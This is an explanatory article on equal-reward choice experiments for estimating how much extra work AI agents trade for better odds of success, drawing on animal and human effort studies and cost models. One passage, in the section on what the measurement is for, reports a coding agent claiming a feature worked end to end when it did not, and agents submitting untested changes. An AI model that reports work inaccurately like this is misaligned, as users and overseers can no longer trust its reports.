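# Measuring how AI agents trade effort against the risk of failure: equal-reward choice experiments

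## What an equal-reward choice experiment is

An equal-reward choice experiment measures how much extra work an artificial agent will do to make failure less likely. The experimenter offers the agent two ways of doing a task. Both bring the same reward on success, but they differ in the work required, the chance of success, or both. The agent picks one and carries it out. By repeating this with different amounts of work and chances of success, the experimenter can estimate how many extra steps the agent will take to raise its chance of success by a given amount. The idea comes from economics and from laboratory work on effort in animals and people. Researchers have begun to study related questions in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

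Suppose two options each give 100 points on success and nothing on failure. Option A takes 20 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. Option B takes 8 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that picks A takes 12 extra steps for a success rate 15 percentage points higher, which suggests that the better odds are worth at least that much work to it. An agent that picks B accepts a higher risk of failure to save the 12 steps.

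One trial is only weak evidence of the agent's preference. The agent may have picked whichever option came first, ignored the numbers, or doubted the 95% figure. Even if it weighed the options, its choice only sets a bound, because an agent that takes A at 20 steps might also take it at 40. So the experimenter repeats the trial, lengthening A until the agent switches to B. The values at the switch are the indifference point, and they give an exchange rate, which is how much success probability the agent gives up to save one step.

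The 100-point reward does not shrink as the number of steps grows. An agent that responded only to the points in this one trial would therefore choose A however long it was. If an agent chooses B, something other than this trial's points must give it a reason to save steps. Its training may have penalised long runs. Or it may treat the trial as one of many under a fixed budget of steps, in which case B earns more points overall and choosing it is not a sign of avoiding work. The instructions have to state whether saved steps have any other use.

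### The basic terms

An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions toward some outcome, adjusting later actions to the results of earlier ones. It may be a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, or a language model with access to tools such as a command line. Economists use the word differently, and Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the shared vocabulary causes persistent confusion. Rawat also notes that economists put much of their effort into recovering an objective from data, while engineers usually take the objective as given and compute the behaviour that serves it. An equal-reward choice experiment applies the economists' approach to an AI agent, using its choices to infer its objective.

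Effort cost is what the agent uses up on an option. For a language model, the natural units are steps, tokens (the chunks of text that it reads and writes), tool calls and computing power. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) use a weighted sum of waiting time, tokens, tool calls and files opened. They also report the raw counts because the weights are a matter of choice. The unit can change which option appears to take less effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning settings on tasks that a model solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, averaged 21.5 calls per task, against 5.4 at the low setting, and cost 4.58 times as much. Counting only reasoning tokens would make the agent appear to use less effort with reasoning off.

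Success probability is the chance that an option leads to the reward. The experimenter can state it or let the agent learn it from repeated attempts. Either way, the agent's own estimate may differ from the actual probability.

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from an agent's choices rather than from what the agent reports about itself. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) count a language model's choice as revealed only if the model then has to perform the task it picked. They use "revealed preference" to mean a disposition to choose, without claiming that the model feels anything, so calling an agent averse to work describes a pattern in its choices.

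*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out several conditions the pattern must meet before it reveals anything stable. For example, the model should answer with one of the options offered, and when two labels stand for the same option, it should be equally likely to choose either label. Some models would fail the label test. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of their options and still had to correct for large position biases in several of the 20 models they studied.

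### The three designs

The two options can differ in effort, in odds or in both, which gives three kinds of trial. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Design | One option | Other option | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, different effort | 20 steps, 90% | 8 steps, 90% | Does the agent avoid work? |
| Equal effort, different odds | 12 steps, 95% | 12 steps, 80% | Does the agent attend to the odds? |
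| Effort against odds | 20 steps, 95% | 8 steps, 80% | How much work will it trade for better odds? |

Because the odds of success are equal, the shorter option's only advantage is that it saves 12 steps. An agent that keeps choosing it is avoiding work. An agent that keeps choosing the longer option may suspect that it is more likely to succeed, which would be reasonable because the longer route is the more careful one in most real tasks.

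Equal odds of success are hard to arrange. Psychologists have a human version of this trial, called the demand selection task. People choose between two streams of quick judgements about digits, one of which switches rules more often, and they get no incentive to prefer either (*Is it cognitive effort you measure?*). In a large sample, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found mean accuracy of 0.95 on the easier stream and 0.93 on the harder one. The gap is small, but people may choose the easier stream partly because they are more likely to answer correctly on it.

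The closest published experiment on language models is by Wang and colleagues. They let each model choose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items to sort, convert or invent, and then made it do the version it chose. The experiment is relevant to whether models avoid work, but it is not fully an equal-reward trial, because neither version had a stated payoff and the longer one left more room for mistakes.

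A trial with equal effort and different odds is a dominance check, meaning that one option is better in one respect and worse in none. Any agent that gives weight to the points should choose the 95% option. If it often doesn't, either it is not reading the numbers or the points do not matter to it, and its other choices can't be used to estimate an exchange rate between effort and risk. The equal-odds trial, in which one option takes fewer steps, is a dominance check only if the agent prefers fewer steps, which is what the trial tests.

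When effort pulls against odds, as in the A and B of the opening example, the choice depends on both. The simpler trials are what make it readable. Take an agent that picks A every time. If it also picks the shorter option whenever the odds are equal, then steps do cost it something, and it is paying that cost to avoid failure. But if it splits evenly when the odds are equal, steps may cost it nothing at all, and its choice of A reveals very little about failure aversion, the willingness to spend effort on better odds. (Failure aversion is also distinct from risk aversion in the economist's sense, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same expected value.)

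No published study appears to have run all three kinds of trial on language-model agents.

### Why the reward stays the same

Most effort experiments offer a larger or better reward for the harder option. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes the usual setup for laboratory animals, which can press a lever for food they like or eat freely available ordinary chow. A well-known human version is the Effort-Expenditure for Rewards Task. In *Effort-based decision making in schizotypy and its relationship with amotivation*, the task's easy option was 30 button presses in 7 seconds with the index finger, for $1. The hard option was 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the weaker hand, for between $1.24 and $4.12.

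A person who takes the easy dollar may have little use for three more dollars, dislike the pressing, or expect to run out of time, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The task also sets the same odds of payment for both options on any given trial (12, 50 or 88%), so choosing the harder option never improves the odds.

Researchers who need to vary the reward can still separate its influence from that of effort if they collect enough data. The first experiment in *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* linked apathy to how much physical effort people exerted, but did not show whether apathetic participants responded differently to the reward or to the effort. In a further experiment, the researchers offered many combinations of reward and effort, found the point at which each person accepted half the time (the indifference point), and fitted a model with a separate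 sensitivity to each. The two sensitivities do seem to be separable. In *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, patients needed larger rewards than healthy controls before they would take on effort, yet the two groups did not differ in their effort indifference points. This approach requires a long series of offers and an assumption about how reward and effort combine.

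Equal rewards make an agent's choice easier to interpret. If option A offered 150 points and option B offered 100, an agent might choose A for the extra 50 points, regardless of the odds. When both options offer 100 points, however much the agent values points, the reward is worth the same in both. The choice then depends on the differences in odds and steps.

How much an agent values the reward still affects its choices. An agent that values 100 points highly will take more steps for the same increase in its chance of success than an agent that values them less, even if both are equally averse to extra steps. Fixing the reward makes it easier to compare two options for one agent, but it is not enough for comparing two agents.

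The choice also doesn't separate effort from delay, because 20 steps usually take longer than 8. *Worth working for* lists time as a separate drawback from risk and effort. Engineers often train reinforcement-learning agents with discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. Such an agent will lean toward B even if nothing penalises the steps themselves.

### What "reward" means to the agent

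A person in a laboratory is rewarded with money they can take home, while a reinforcement-learning agent's reward is a number that the training program computes after the agent acts. The learning algorithm uses that number to make some actions more likely in future. People disagree about whether the trained agent pursues the number. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in general it does not, at least when trained with a common family of methods called model-free policy gradients. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. The button press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were about trash, so training would probably produce an agent that puts trash away and has no particular interest in the button. A commenter in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* objects that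 the claim fails even for this family of methods, because training can produce an inner algorithm that itself learns.

The dispute matters for the A and B trial because, if training shaped habits more than it instilled a pursuit of points, an agent can favor one of two options with the same reward. A robot whose long routes usually earned reward in training may take the long route again, and the 95% may not affect its choice.

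The reward for a language model can take several forms. The simplest is points defined in the prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offers a number of "Tokens" and presents the same choice in many wordings, including an office memo and mock-archaic English. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) instead asks the model to imagine that it has $25,000 in the bank, can spend money as it likes, and is about to receive a payment from its developers. Other experiments could use a task score, such as the share of tests that a program passes, or a payoff to someone else, such as working software for a user.

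None of these is guaranteed to matter to the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that promising a model outcomes it ranks highly did not improve its work. A model trained to be helpful might also choose A because a user would presumably want the task to succeed, regardless of the 100 points.

An option's content can also outweigh its price. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let models from the developer Anthropic choose among four rooms with different reading matter. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its favoured theme 55% of the time on average. That share fell to 28% when the room cost ten times as much to enter as the room with aversive content, and to 25% when it paid a tenth as much. Prices affected the choices considerably, but a model that responded only to price would almost never have chosen the favoured room. An equal-reward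 experiment should therefore use the same kind of work in both options and vary only the amount of work and the odds of success. Otherwise, a model's preference for one task over another will be mistaken for a preference about effort.

### What the measurement is for

An agent that saves steps may skip the check that would have caught an error. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place and that the feature worked end to end. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column it needed. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by agents and found 15 (6.0%) in which the agent changed its program after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. In another 71 (28.5%), the agent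 did run checks, but the program and the calculations it was checked against shared the same mistake, so more checks of that kind would not have helped.

Agents can also put in too much effort. Yin and Feng describe an agent that took several minutes over a two-line change to a web page because it re-read the icon library and re-analysed the whole project before editing anything. Sun and colleagues found that on tasks a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Some of the extra effort went into checking. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest settings, its average number of verification actions rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The researchers chose the effort setting in that study, so the figures measure how much the extra caution cost but don't show whether the model would have chosen it.

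It is hard to infer an agent's preferences from records of finished work, because the records often don't show how likely the agent thought an error was. The agent that declared its task complete may have been saving steps, or it may have thought a remaining error was very unlikely, and the analysts who classified the case could not determine the cause. An equal-reward trial fixes the payoff and states the steps and the odds in advance, which makes it easier to tell an agent that is unwilling to spend steps on a check from one that thinks the check is unnecessary.

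## Experiments on effort with animals and people

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed the law of less work, which holds that when two options bring equally good rewards but take different amounts of work, an animal gradually learns to take the easier one. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) reports that experiments with equal rewards typically found this bias. But the bias only shows that animals prefer to avoid work. To measure how strongly they prefer it, the experimenter has to offer something in return for the extra work and see how much of it the animal needs. In most animal studies this has been a better reward, as *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) explains.

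### Animals working for food and water

In a progressive-ratio schedule, a rat presses a lever for food, and each reward takes more presses than the one before, perhaps 5, then 10, then 15. The break point is the largest number of presses the rat makes for a single reward before it gives up. Researchers have traditionally used it to measure how much the animal values the reward. *Putting desire on a budget* points out that it also reflects how burdensome the animal finds the pressing. Animals with more dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, work to a higher break point, and researchers disagree about whether the dopamine makes the food more attractive or the pressing less burdensome. Either change would raise the break point, so researchers can't tell from the break point alone which one occurred.

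*Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* describes a version of the T-maze test in which a rat chooses between two arms of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds more food behind a barrier that the rat has to climb, and the other holds less food with a lower barrier or none. The experimenter counts how often the rat chooses the arm with more food. Rats choose it less often after receiving a drug that blocks dopamine. According to *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, these rats can still tell the two rewards apart and still want food, which suggests that the drug reduced their willingness to climb.

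Bardgett, Depenbrock and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Modulates Effort-Based Decision-Making in Rats*, used the maze to measure how much food rats would give up to avoid a climb. Their rats chose between eight pellets and two, and learned to climb progressively higher barriers for the eight. In a 2009 commentary, Salamone traces the method to a maze procedure that he and his colleagues published in 1994. In this approach, called effort discounting, the experimenter adjusts the reward or the difficulty until the animal is indifferent between the two options. If a rat switched when the barrier arm held four pellets and the open arm held two, it would be giving up about two pellets to avoid the climb.

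Effort here is hard to separate from delay, as it is with an agent's steps. *Refining the study of decision-making in animals* describes a two-lever version in which a rat gets food after one press of the low-effort lever but must press the high-effort lever many times, so the food also takes longer to arrive.

*When is it Worth Working?*, a neuroscientist's account of an experiment in their own lab, is about choosing between working and not working at all. The rats lived in cages where they could get water only by sorting pictures on a computer, earning a drop for each correct answer. They sorted correctly 80% of the time. The researchers defined the wage as the chance of success multiplied by the size of the drop, and changed the drop size every few weeks. The rats did more trials when the drops were small, and got enough water to meet their needs. With large drops, they did fewer trials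 but took in up to three times as much water.

The researchers explained both patterns with a model in which the rat does the amount of work that gives it the highest utility, an economic term for how much an outcome is worth to the one receiving it. The model's only two adjustable numbers are the amount of water at which the rat has had enough and its aversion to work. Fitting the model to behavior at several levels of water per trial helps to separate how much the rat values the water from how much it dislikes the work, which a single break point cannot do. A raw count of trials is misleading because the same rat did more work when it got less water per trial.

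The odds and the drop size are interchangeable in calculating the wage. But a rat that disliked failure itself might prefer a 95% chance of a small drop to a 50% chance of a larger one with the same average yield. The experiment varied only the drop size, so it can't show whether rats have this preference.

### The demand selection task

The closest precedent for the equal-reward choice is the demand selection task, which Kool and colleagues designed to test whether Hull's law also holds for mental work. In their first experiment, 43 people each made 500 choices between two decks of cards on a screen. Every card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, the person said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In the easier deck, the colour matched the previous trial's 90% of the time, so the person could mostly keep using the same rule. In the harder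 deck, it matched only 10% of the time.

The experimenters didn't mention this difference. They told people to move between the decks as they liked, and to choose one more often if they began to prefer it. Participants received course credit or a small payment for taking part, whichever deck they used. On average they chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found a similar average, 65%, in about 800 people.

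A wish to avoid mistakes does not seem to fully explain this preference. People made errors on 1.7% of trials with the easier deck and 2.6% with the harder one, but the 14 people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. In a second experiment, which used letters instead of numbers, a recent mistake did not seem to discourage people from repeating their previous choice. They repeated it 73% of the time after a block without errors and 72% of the time after a block with at least one.

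A further test used subtraction problems. People chose the easier option, whose problems needed no carrying, 73% of the time. Kool and colleagues then counted only the choices that each person made before the first error in a run. The share fell to 62%, which was still significantly above half. Errors may explain some of the drop, but so may learning, because each run used new symbols for the two options and people had to discover again which was easier. People can also expect errors before they make any, and none of these checks measured those expectations. Together, the checks are good evidence that error avoidance doesn't explain the whole preference, but they don't rule out that it explains part of it.

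Kool and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- **Finishing early.** The participants in the card experiment believed that they would work for a fixed hour, so choosing the easier deck would not have let them leave sooner.
- **Pleasing the experimenter.** Twelve people said they had not noticed that the decks differed in how often the rule switched, even after the experimenters told them. They chose the easier deck 71% of the time.
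- **Liking a colour or position.** A few people in the first two experiments seemed to prefer the harder option. When the researchers changed the look and position of the options from run to run, nobody showed a strong preference for it.

People may also have wanted to reach each goal quickly, since harder trials took longer. To test this, the researchers built a game in which players won by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. Sometimes the board suddenly changed, leaving a player who had been filling it with a nearly empty board that was faster to clear. Changing goals meant reversing which key to press for each colour. Players gave up some time to avoid this mental switch. After the board changed, they chose the slower goal 43% of the time, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no earlier goal to abandon.

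The gap almost vanished (32% against 30%) in a group that earned money for each finished game. Paying ten cents per game instead of one made no detectable difference, possibly because one cent was already enough to remove the bias. An experiment that pays too much for success could therefore miss a real aversion to effort.

Ability also affects these choices, but people who pick the easier task aren't necessarily bad at the harder one. In another experiment by Kool and colleagues, with 19 people, those who slowed down more when the rule switched also avoided switching more (a correlation of 0.54). In the larger sample, however, people with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more (0.21).

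The demand selection task measures how often people choose the easier task, which shows whether they avoid effort but not how much accuracy they would give up to avoid it. One person's result can also be hard to interpret. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* classed 26 of 38 people as indifferent, nine as avoiding the harder task and three as preferring it. Each person made only 18 choices, and the study's simulation of random choosers implies that someone had to pick the easy task about 14 times to count as avoiding the hard one. Someone who picked the easy task 68% of the time, the average in the card experiment, would have counted as indifferent.

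### Paying people for harder work

*Wagers for work* distinguishes two ways to learn which tasks people find burdensome. Researchers can see which tasks people avoid when the rewards are equivalent, as in demand selection, or they can see how much pay people require to do each task.

In the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, people choose between an easy task of 30 button presses and a hard task of 100 for a chance to win money. Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) developed it in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?* to study anhedonia, a reduced motivation for rewards or reduced sensitivity to them. Their 61 participants chose the hard task more often when the odds of payment were higher, and those with more anhedonia chose it less often.

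Both options carry the same odds of payment, so the effect of the odds doesn't show that people work to avoid failure. Suppose the hard task pays $3 and the easy one $1. Choosing the hard task adds $1.76 to the average payment at 88% odds but only $0.24 at 12%, so people have more reason to choose it when the odds are high. Participants completed between 96% and 100% of the trials they took on, so when they went unpaid, it was nearly always because they lost a lottery held after the work.

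The time limit also makes individual choices harder to interpret. Participants had 20 minutes, and a hard trial took about 30 seconds, compared with 15 for an easy one, so someone might choose the easy task to leave time for better offers. Treadway and colleagues deliberately built in this trade-off so that always choosing one option would not be the best strategy.

In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort, using a procedure called cognitive effort discounting. Participants practised the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the person judges whether each matches the letter N places earlier. They then chose between repeating the easiest level (N = 1) for a variable amount and a harder level for $2. The easy offer started at $1, rose when the person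 chose the hard level and fell when they chose the easy one, with each adjustment half the size of the last. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the two options were equally attractive. This stepwise adjustment is called titration.

For adults aged 18 to 30, doing the 4-back for $2 was worth as much on average as doing the 1-back for $0.98, so they needed $1.02 more to take on the harder level. Adults aged 63 to 88 needed $1.60 more. This age difference may not extend to other kinds of effort. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, which pools several studies, finds no significant effect of age on effort preferences overall, though a small number of studies suggest one for mental effort.

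Westbrook and colleagues tried to separate effort from failure by telling participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on performance, so the harder level was no less likely to pay. People did perform worse as N increased, but they still valued harder levels less after statistical controls for accuracy and speed. The procedure keeps the odds of payment equal and varies the money. An equal-reward experiment could adapt this titration by fixing the money and lowering the easy option's chance of success until the person switches to the hard one.

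### When effort is not a cost

People sometimes value an outcome more because they worked for it. *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, 2025) reports an experiment in which 91 people chose between money and a mug worth 15 Polish zloty that came with a climb of 45 to 270 stairs. Some would have to climb the stairs to get the mug, while others were told that they had already climbed them and now owned it. The researchers adjusted the money offered to find each person's indifference point at every level of effort.

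In the "real" condition, participants first climbed 270 steps on a machine and saw the actual mug, and they later received the outcome of one of their choices. As the number of stairs increased, participants looking ahead to the climb chose the mug less often, while those looking back on it chose the mug more often. When both the effort and the rewards were imaginary, more stairs made the mug less attractive whether participants were looking ahead or back.

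Marcowski and colleagues account for these differences with a model in which effort adds value and subtracts it at the same time:

value = x × [1 + w·a·E^b − (1 − w)·c·E^d]

Here x is the value of the mug without any effort and E is the effort as a share of the maximum. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the positive side counts. The numbers a and c set the strength of the two sides, while b and d set how quickly each grows. If a, b, c and d are all 2 and w is 0.2, a climb of half the maximum reduces the value of a 15-zloty mug to 10.5 zloty. If w is 0.8, the same climb raises it to 19.5 zloty. The model correctly predicted 71% to 73% of the choices researchers held back from the fitting, compared with about 67% for the best competing models.

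The evidence that past effort adds value is weaker than the evidence that future effort reduces it. The estimated effect of past effort was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. Everyone in the real condition had also climbed the same 270 steps, so nobody had made a separate 45-step climb for a mug that supposedly took 45 steps. Still, the result is a reason to offer an agent its choice before any work begins, because an agent halfway through a long task faces a different decision.

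The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed in 1992 that effort itself becomes less aversive when effortful behaviour repeatedly earns rewards, an effect he called learned industriousness. Kool and colleagues note that this idea is compatible with the law of less work, because effort can still count against an action even when a sense of achievement outweighs it.

Whether people avoid effort also depends on the alternative. In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, 2022), people who could add either 1 or 3 to each digit in a string chose the harder sum only 39% of the time. A different group, who could either add 3 or do nothing for ten seconds, chose the sum about 60% of the time. People rated doing nothing as less demanding but more boring. Across 12 studies, Wu and colleagues found little evidence that people avoid effort when the alternative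 is doing nothing.

A person may also choose a hard task because it is not very hard for them. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easy task, but some took the difficult one as the possible reward increased. How much a person's performance suffered on the difficult task helped predict whether they did. Experimenters should likewise measure how many steps each option takes an AI agent, because a task labelled "hard" may not be hard for that agent.

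### What carries over to machines

An experimenter can give an AI agent a forced choice, adjust the terms and look for an indifference point, as with a rat or a person. There is also some evidence of effort avoidance in a machine. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes an artificial agent trained on the Stroop task, in which the correct response is the colour of the letters, not the colour the word names. Like people, the agent favoured a version with fewer conflicts between the two. Its training penalised controlled behaviour that departed from a set of default habits, and the largest departures came on the conflict trials. Such a penalty can thus produce the same bias as human effort avoidance in a system that doesn't get tired.

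Titration needs some adaptation if the agent's choices are noisy. Suppose someone in Westbrook and colleagues' procedure has a true indifference point of $1.30 but accidentally picks the easy option on the first choice. The offer for that option drops from $1 to $0.50, and the five remaining adjustments can raise it only to about $0.98. Repeating trials across a fixed range of values avoids this problem. Repetition is also easier with a language model because the experimenter can start every trial in a fresh conversation, whereas people remember earlier trials and get tired.

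These agents have no direct equivalent of hunger, thirst or muscular strain. In *Motivational states influence effort-based decision making in rats*, Mai, Sommer and Hauber (2011) studied how states such as hunger alter a rat's choices, and the rats that worked for water slowed down as they drank. Points in a prompt don't satisfy a physical need, so an agent has no natural stopping point unless its instructions or training supply one.

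Wu and colleagues describe a theory that mental effort feels unpleasant because people have a limited capacity for mental control, and using it on one task means giving up the reward it could have brought on another. This explanation may apply more directly to machines, since an agent with a fixed budget of steps for several tasks faces the same constraint.

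## How many steps a gain in success is worth

The simplest way to turn an agent's choices into an exchange rate is to assume that every step costs it the same amount. An option is then worth its average reward minus the cost of its steps:

V = pR − kc

In this additive cost model, p is the chance of success, R is the reward, c is the number of steps, and k is the cost of one step in the same units as the reward. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* uses a version of it for mental effort, in which people choose the amount of effort that maximizes the expected value of the outcome minus a cost proportional to the effort. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give an AI agent a similar payoff, a share of the value of its output minus a price for each token. They assume this payoff and work out what the agent should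 do, whereas an equal-reward experiment estimates k from what the agent does.

An agent is indifferent between A and B when the two have the same value. Setting the values equal and rearranging gives:

R(p_A − p_B) = k(c_A − c_B)

k/R = (p_A − p_B) / (c_A − c_B)

The ratio k/R is the exchange rate.

In the opening example (20 steps at 95% against 8 steps at 80%, for 100 points), A is worth 95 − 20k points and B is worth 80 − 8k, where k is the number of points lost per step. Both are worth 70 points when k is 1.25, so the exchange rate is 1.25 percentage points of success per step. An agent that loses 1 point per step should pick A (75 against 72), and one that loses 2 should pick B (64 against 55).

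The choices show only how much an agent minds each step relative to how much it values success. An agent that doubled both would make the same choices, so an estimate of 1.25 points per step is meaningful only relative to the 100 points on offer.

The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt uses as many steps as a successful one. If failures end attempts early, the calculation should use the average number of steps instead. For example, if each option has a constant risk of failure at every step, A takes 19.5 steps on average and B takes 7.3, which lowers the break-even value slightly, to 1.22 points. The correction is larger when failure is more common.

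An agent that can choose any number of steps should continue until the next step adds less than k/R to its chance of success. Sreenivas and Larson assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off, so their agent stops when one more token would add less to its expected reward than the token costs. The agent uses more tokens when it receives a larger share of the reward. In some cases, it switches from a cheap model to a more capable and expensive one once that share passes a threshold, much as an agent would switch from B to A if success became valuable enough.

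### Narrowing down the cost of a step

If an agent picks A in the opening example, it would give up less than 1.25 points to avoid a step. The experimenter can narrow this range by changing the number of steps in A while keeping its success rate at 95% and leaving B unchanged. The last column shows what an agent would choose if it would give up at most 0.9 points to avoid a step.

| Steps in A | Extra steps compared with B | Break-even cost per step | Choice at 0.9 points per step |
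|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 2.50 | A |
| 20 | 12 | 1.25 | A |
| 23 | 15 | 1.00 | A |
| 28 | 20 | 0.75 | B |
| 38 | 30 | 0.50 | B |

This agent switches between 23 and 28 steps, so avoiding one step must be worth between 0.75 and 1 point to it. A further trial with A at 25 steps has a break-even value of 0.88. The agent picks B again, which narrows the range to between 0.88 and 1.

*Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* (Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski, 2017) used a list like this with 114 people. Each page offered a fixed sum for a certain amount of effort, such as 90 squeezes of a hand grip, against a shrinking sum for no effort. When the fixed sum was 80 Polish zloty, the no-effort sum fell from 80 to 0 over 30 rows, mostly 3 zloty at a time. The row where a person switched showed roughly what the reward for effort was worth to them. An AI agent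 that saw the whole list might switch near the middle, so it is safer to give it each pair as a separate trial, in shuffled order.

An agent can also choose by a rule that has no exchange rate between steps and success. Yin and Feng define the ideal way to do a task as the one that takes the least effort while meeting a minimum chance of success. An agent that followed this rule with a minimum of 90% would pick A in every row of the table, even if A took 200 steps. To detect the rule, the experimenter can raise B's chance of success until the agent switches to B, then repeat the procedure with a longer A. An agent with a 90% minimum switches when B reaches 90% both times, whereas the agent that requires a gain of 0.9 points per extra step switches at 84.2% if A takes 20 steps and at 77% if A takes 28.

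### Discounting

An agent that discounts future rewards can have a switch point too, even if it doesn't dislike work. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor g, slightly below 1, so an option that pays after c steps is worth g^c × pR. A is then the better choice when:

g^20 × 0.95 > g^8 × 0.80, or g^12 > 0.842

A and B are worth the same to the agent when its discount factor is about 0.986. At 0.99, A is worth 77.7 points and B is worth 73.8, so the agent picks A. At 0.98, A is worth 63.4 points and B is worth 68.1, so it picks B, even though there is no penalty for taking steps.

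*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains how a discount factor can represent a risk. If every step has a 2% chance of ending the episode before the agent collects its reward, the agent should multiply the reward by 0.98 for each step it has to wait.

Long tasks may well carry this kind of risk. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models a task as a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. If the risk is constant, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord, who wrote the 2025 paper, concluded in 2026 that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across tasks cannot show this, because the tasks differ and the agents still working after an hour may have had easier ones.

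The instructions in an equal-reward trial should therefore state that the 95% and 80% success rates already account for every way an attempt can fail. Otherwise, an agent may reasonably allow for some further risk in A's 12 extra steps.

An experimenter can separate discounting for delay from aversion to effort by making both rewards arrive at the same time. Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015) did this in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, where people squeezed a grip for 12 seconds to earn money. Those who chose the effortless option also had to wait 12 seconds. Białaszek and colleagues equalized delay only among the effortful options, which all took 30 minutes. The effortless sum came at once, so some people may have chosen it to avoid the wait.

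For an AI agent, B could consist of 8 steps of work followed by a pause as long as 12 steps. An agent that only discounts delayed rewards would now pick A, because both rewards arrive at the same time and A is more likely to succeed. One that puts enough weight on avoiding work would still pick B. The pause must not use tokens or tool calls, or incur any penalty, because the agent would then have a reason to avoid waiting too.

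An agent may also discount rewards and dislike work at the same time. *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* combines a discounted reward with a penalty for effort. Suppose an agent discounts the reward by a factor of 0.99 per step and also has a fixed effort penalty per step. It switches to B once that penalty reaches 0.32 points, compared with 1.25 for an agent that doesn't discount. An experimenter who overlooked the discounting would overestimate the penalty almost fourfold.

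### Retries and deadlines

Now suppose that an agent can retry after a failure as often as it likes. An option with success probability p then takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the expected cost of a correct answer from a language model by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. Dividing steps by chance of success gives an average of 20/0.95 = 21.1 steps per success for A and 8/0.80 = 10 for B. Both options eventually earn the 100 points, so B is the sensible choice for an agent with even a slight preference for fewer steps. A would need fewer steps on average only if B's chance of success fell below 38%.

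Allowing one retry is enough to make B the better choice. An agent that tries B, and retries once if it fails, succeeds 96% of the time and uses 9.6 steps on average. One attempt at A succeeds slightly less often and takes about twice as many steps.

These figures assume that every attempt has an 80% chance of success, even after a failure. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose half of a set of tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task completes half of them, an average of two attempts per completed task. Most of the failures are hard tasks, so retrying each failure once raises completion only to 59%, and the average rises to 2.54 attempts. If every task had a 50% chance, the same retries would raise completion to 75% and the average would stay at two.

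Huang found the same problem in records of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software tasks. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from about $0.70 to $1.32. In an equal-reward trial, B's 20% failure rate might likewise come from tasks that the short route can never solve. Retrying B would then gain nothing, and choosing A would give the agent a better chance of success.

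The number of retries an operator allows can show how much money a completed task is worth to them. For OpenHands, Huang estimates that the second attempt cost about $3.02 for each additional completed task, the third $6.96 and the fourth $10.14. An operator who knew these costs and allowed two attempts but not a third would be valuing a completed task at between $3.02 and $6.96.

To rule out retries as the reason an agent chooses B, the experimenter should allow only one attempt and tell the agent that failure is final. Running the same pair with retries allowed gives a useful comparison. An agent that picks A when failure is final but B when it can retry is probably taking the retries into account. An agent that picks B in both conditions either has some other reason or doesn't believe that failure is final.

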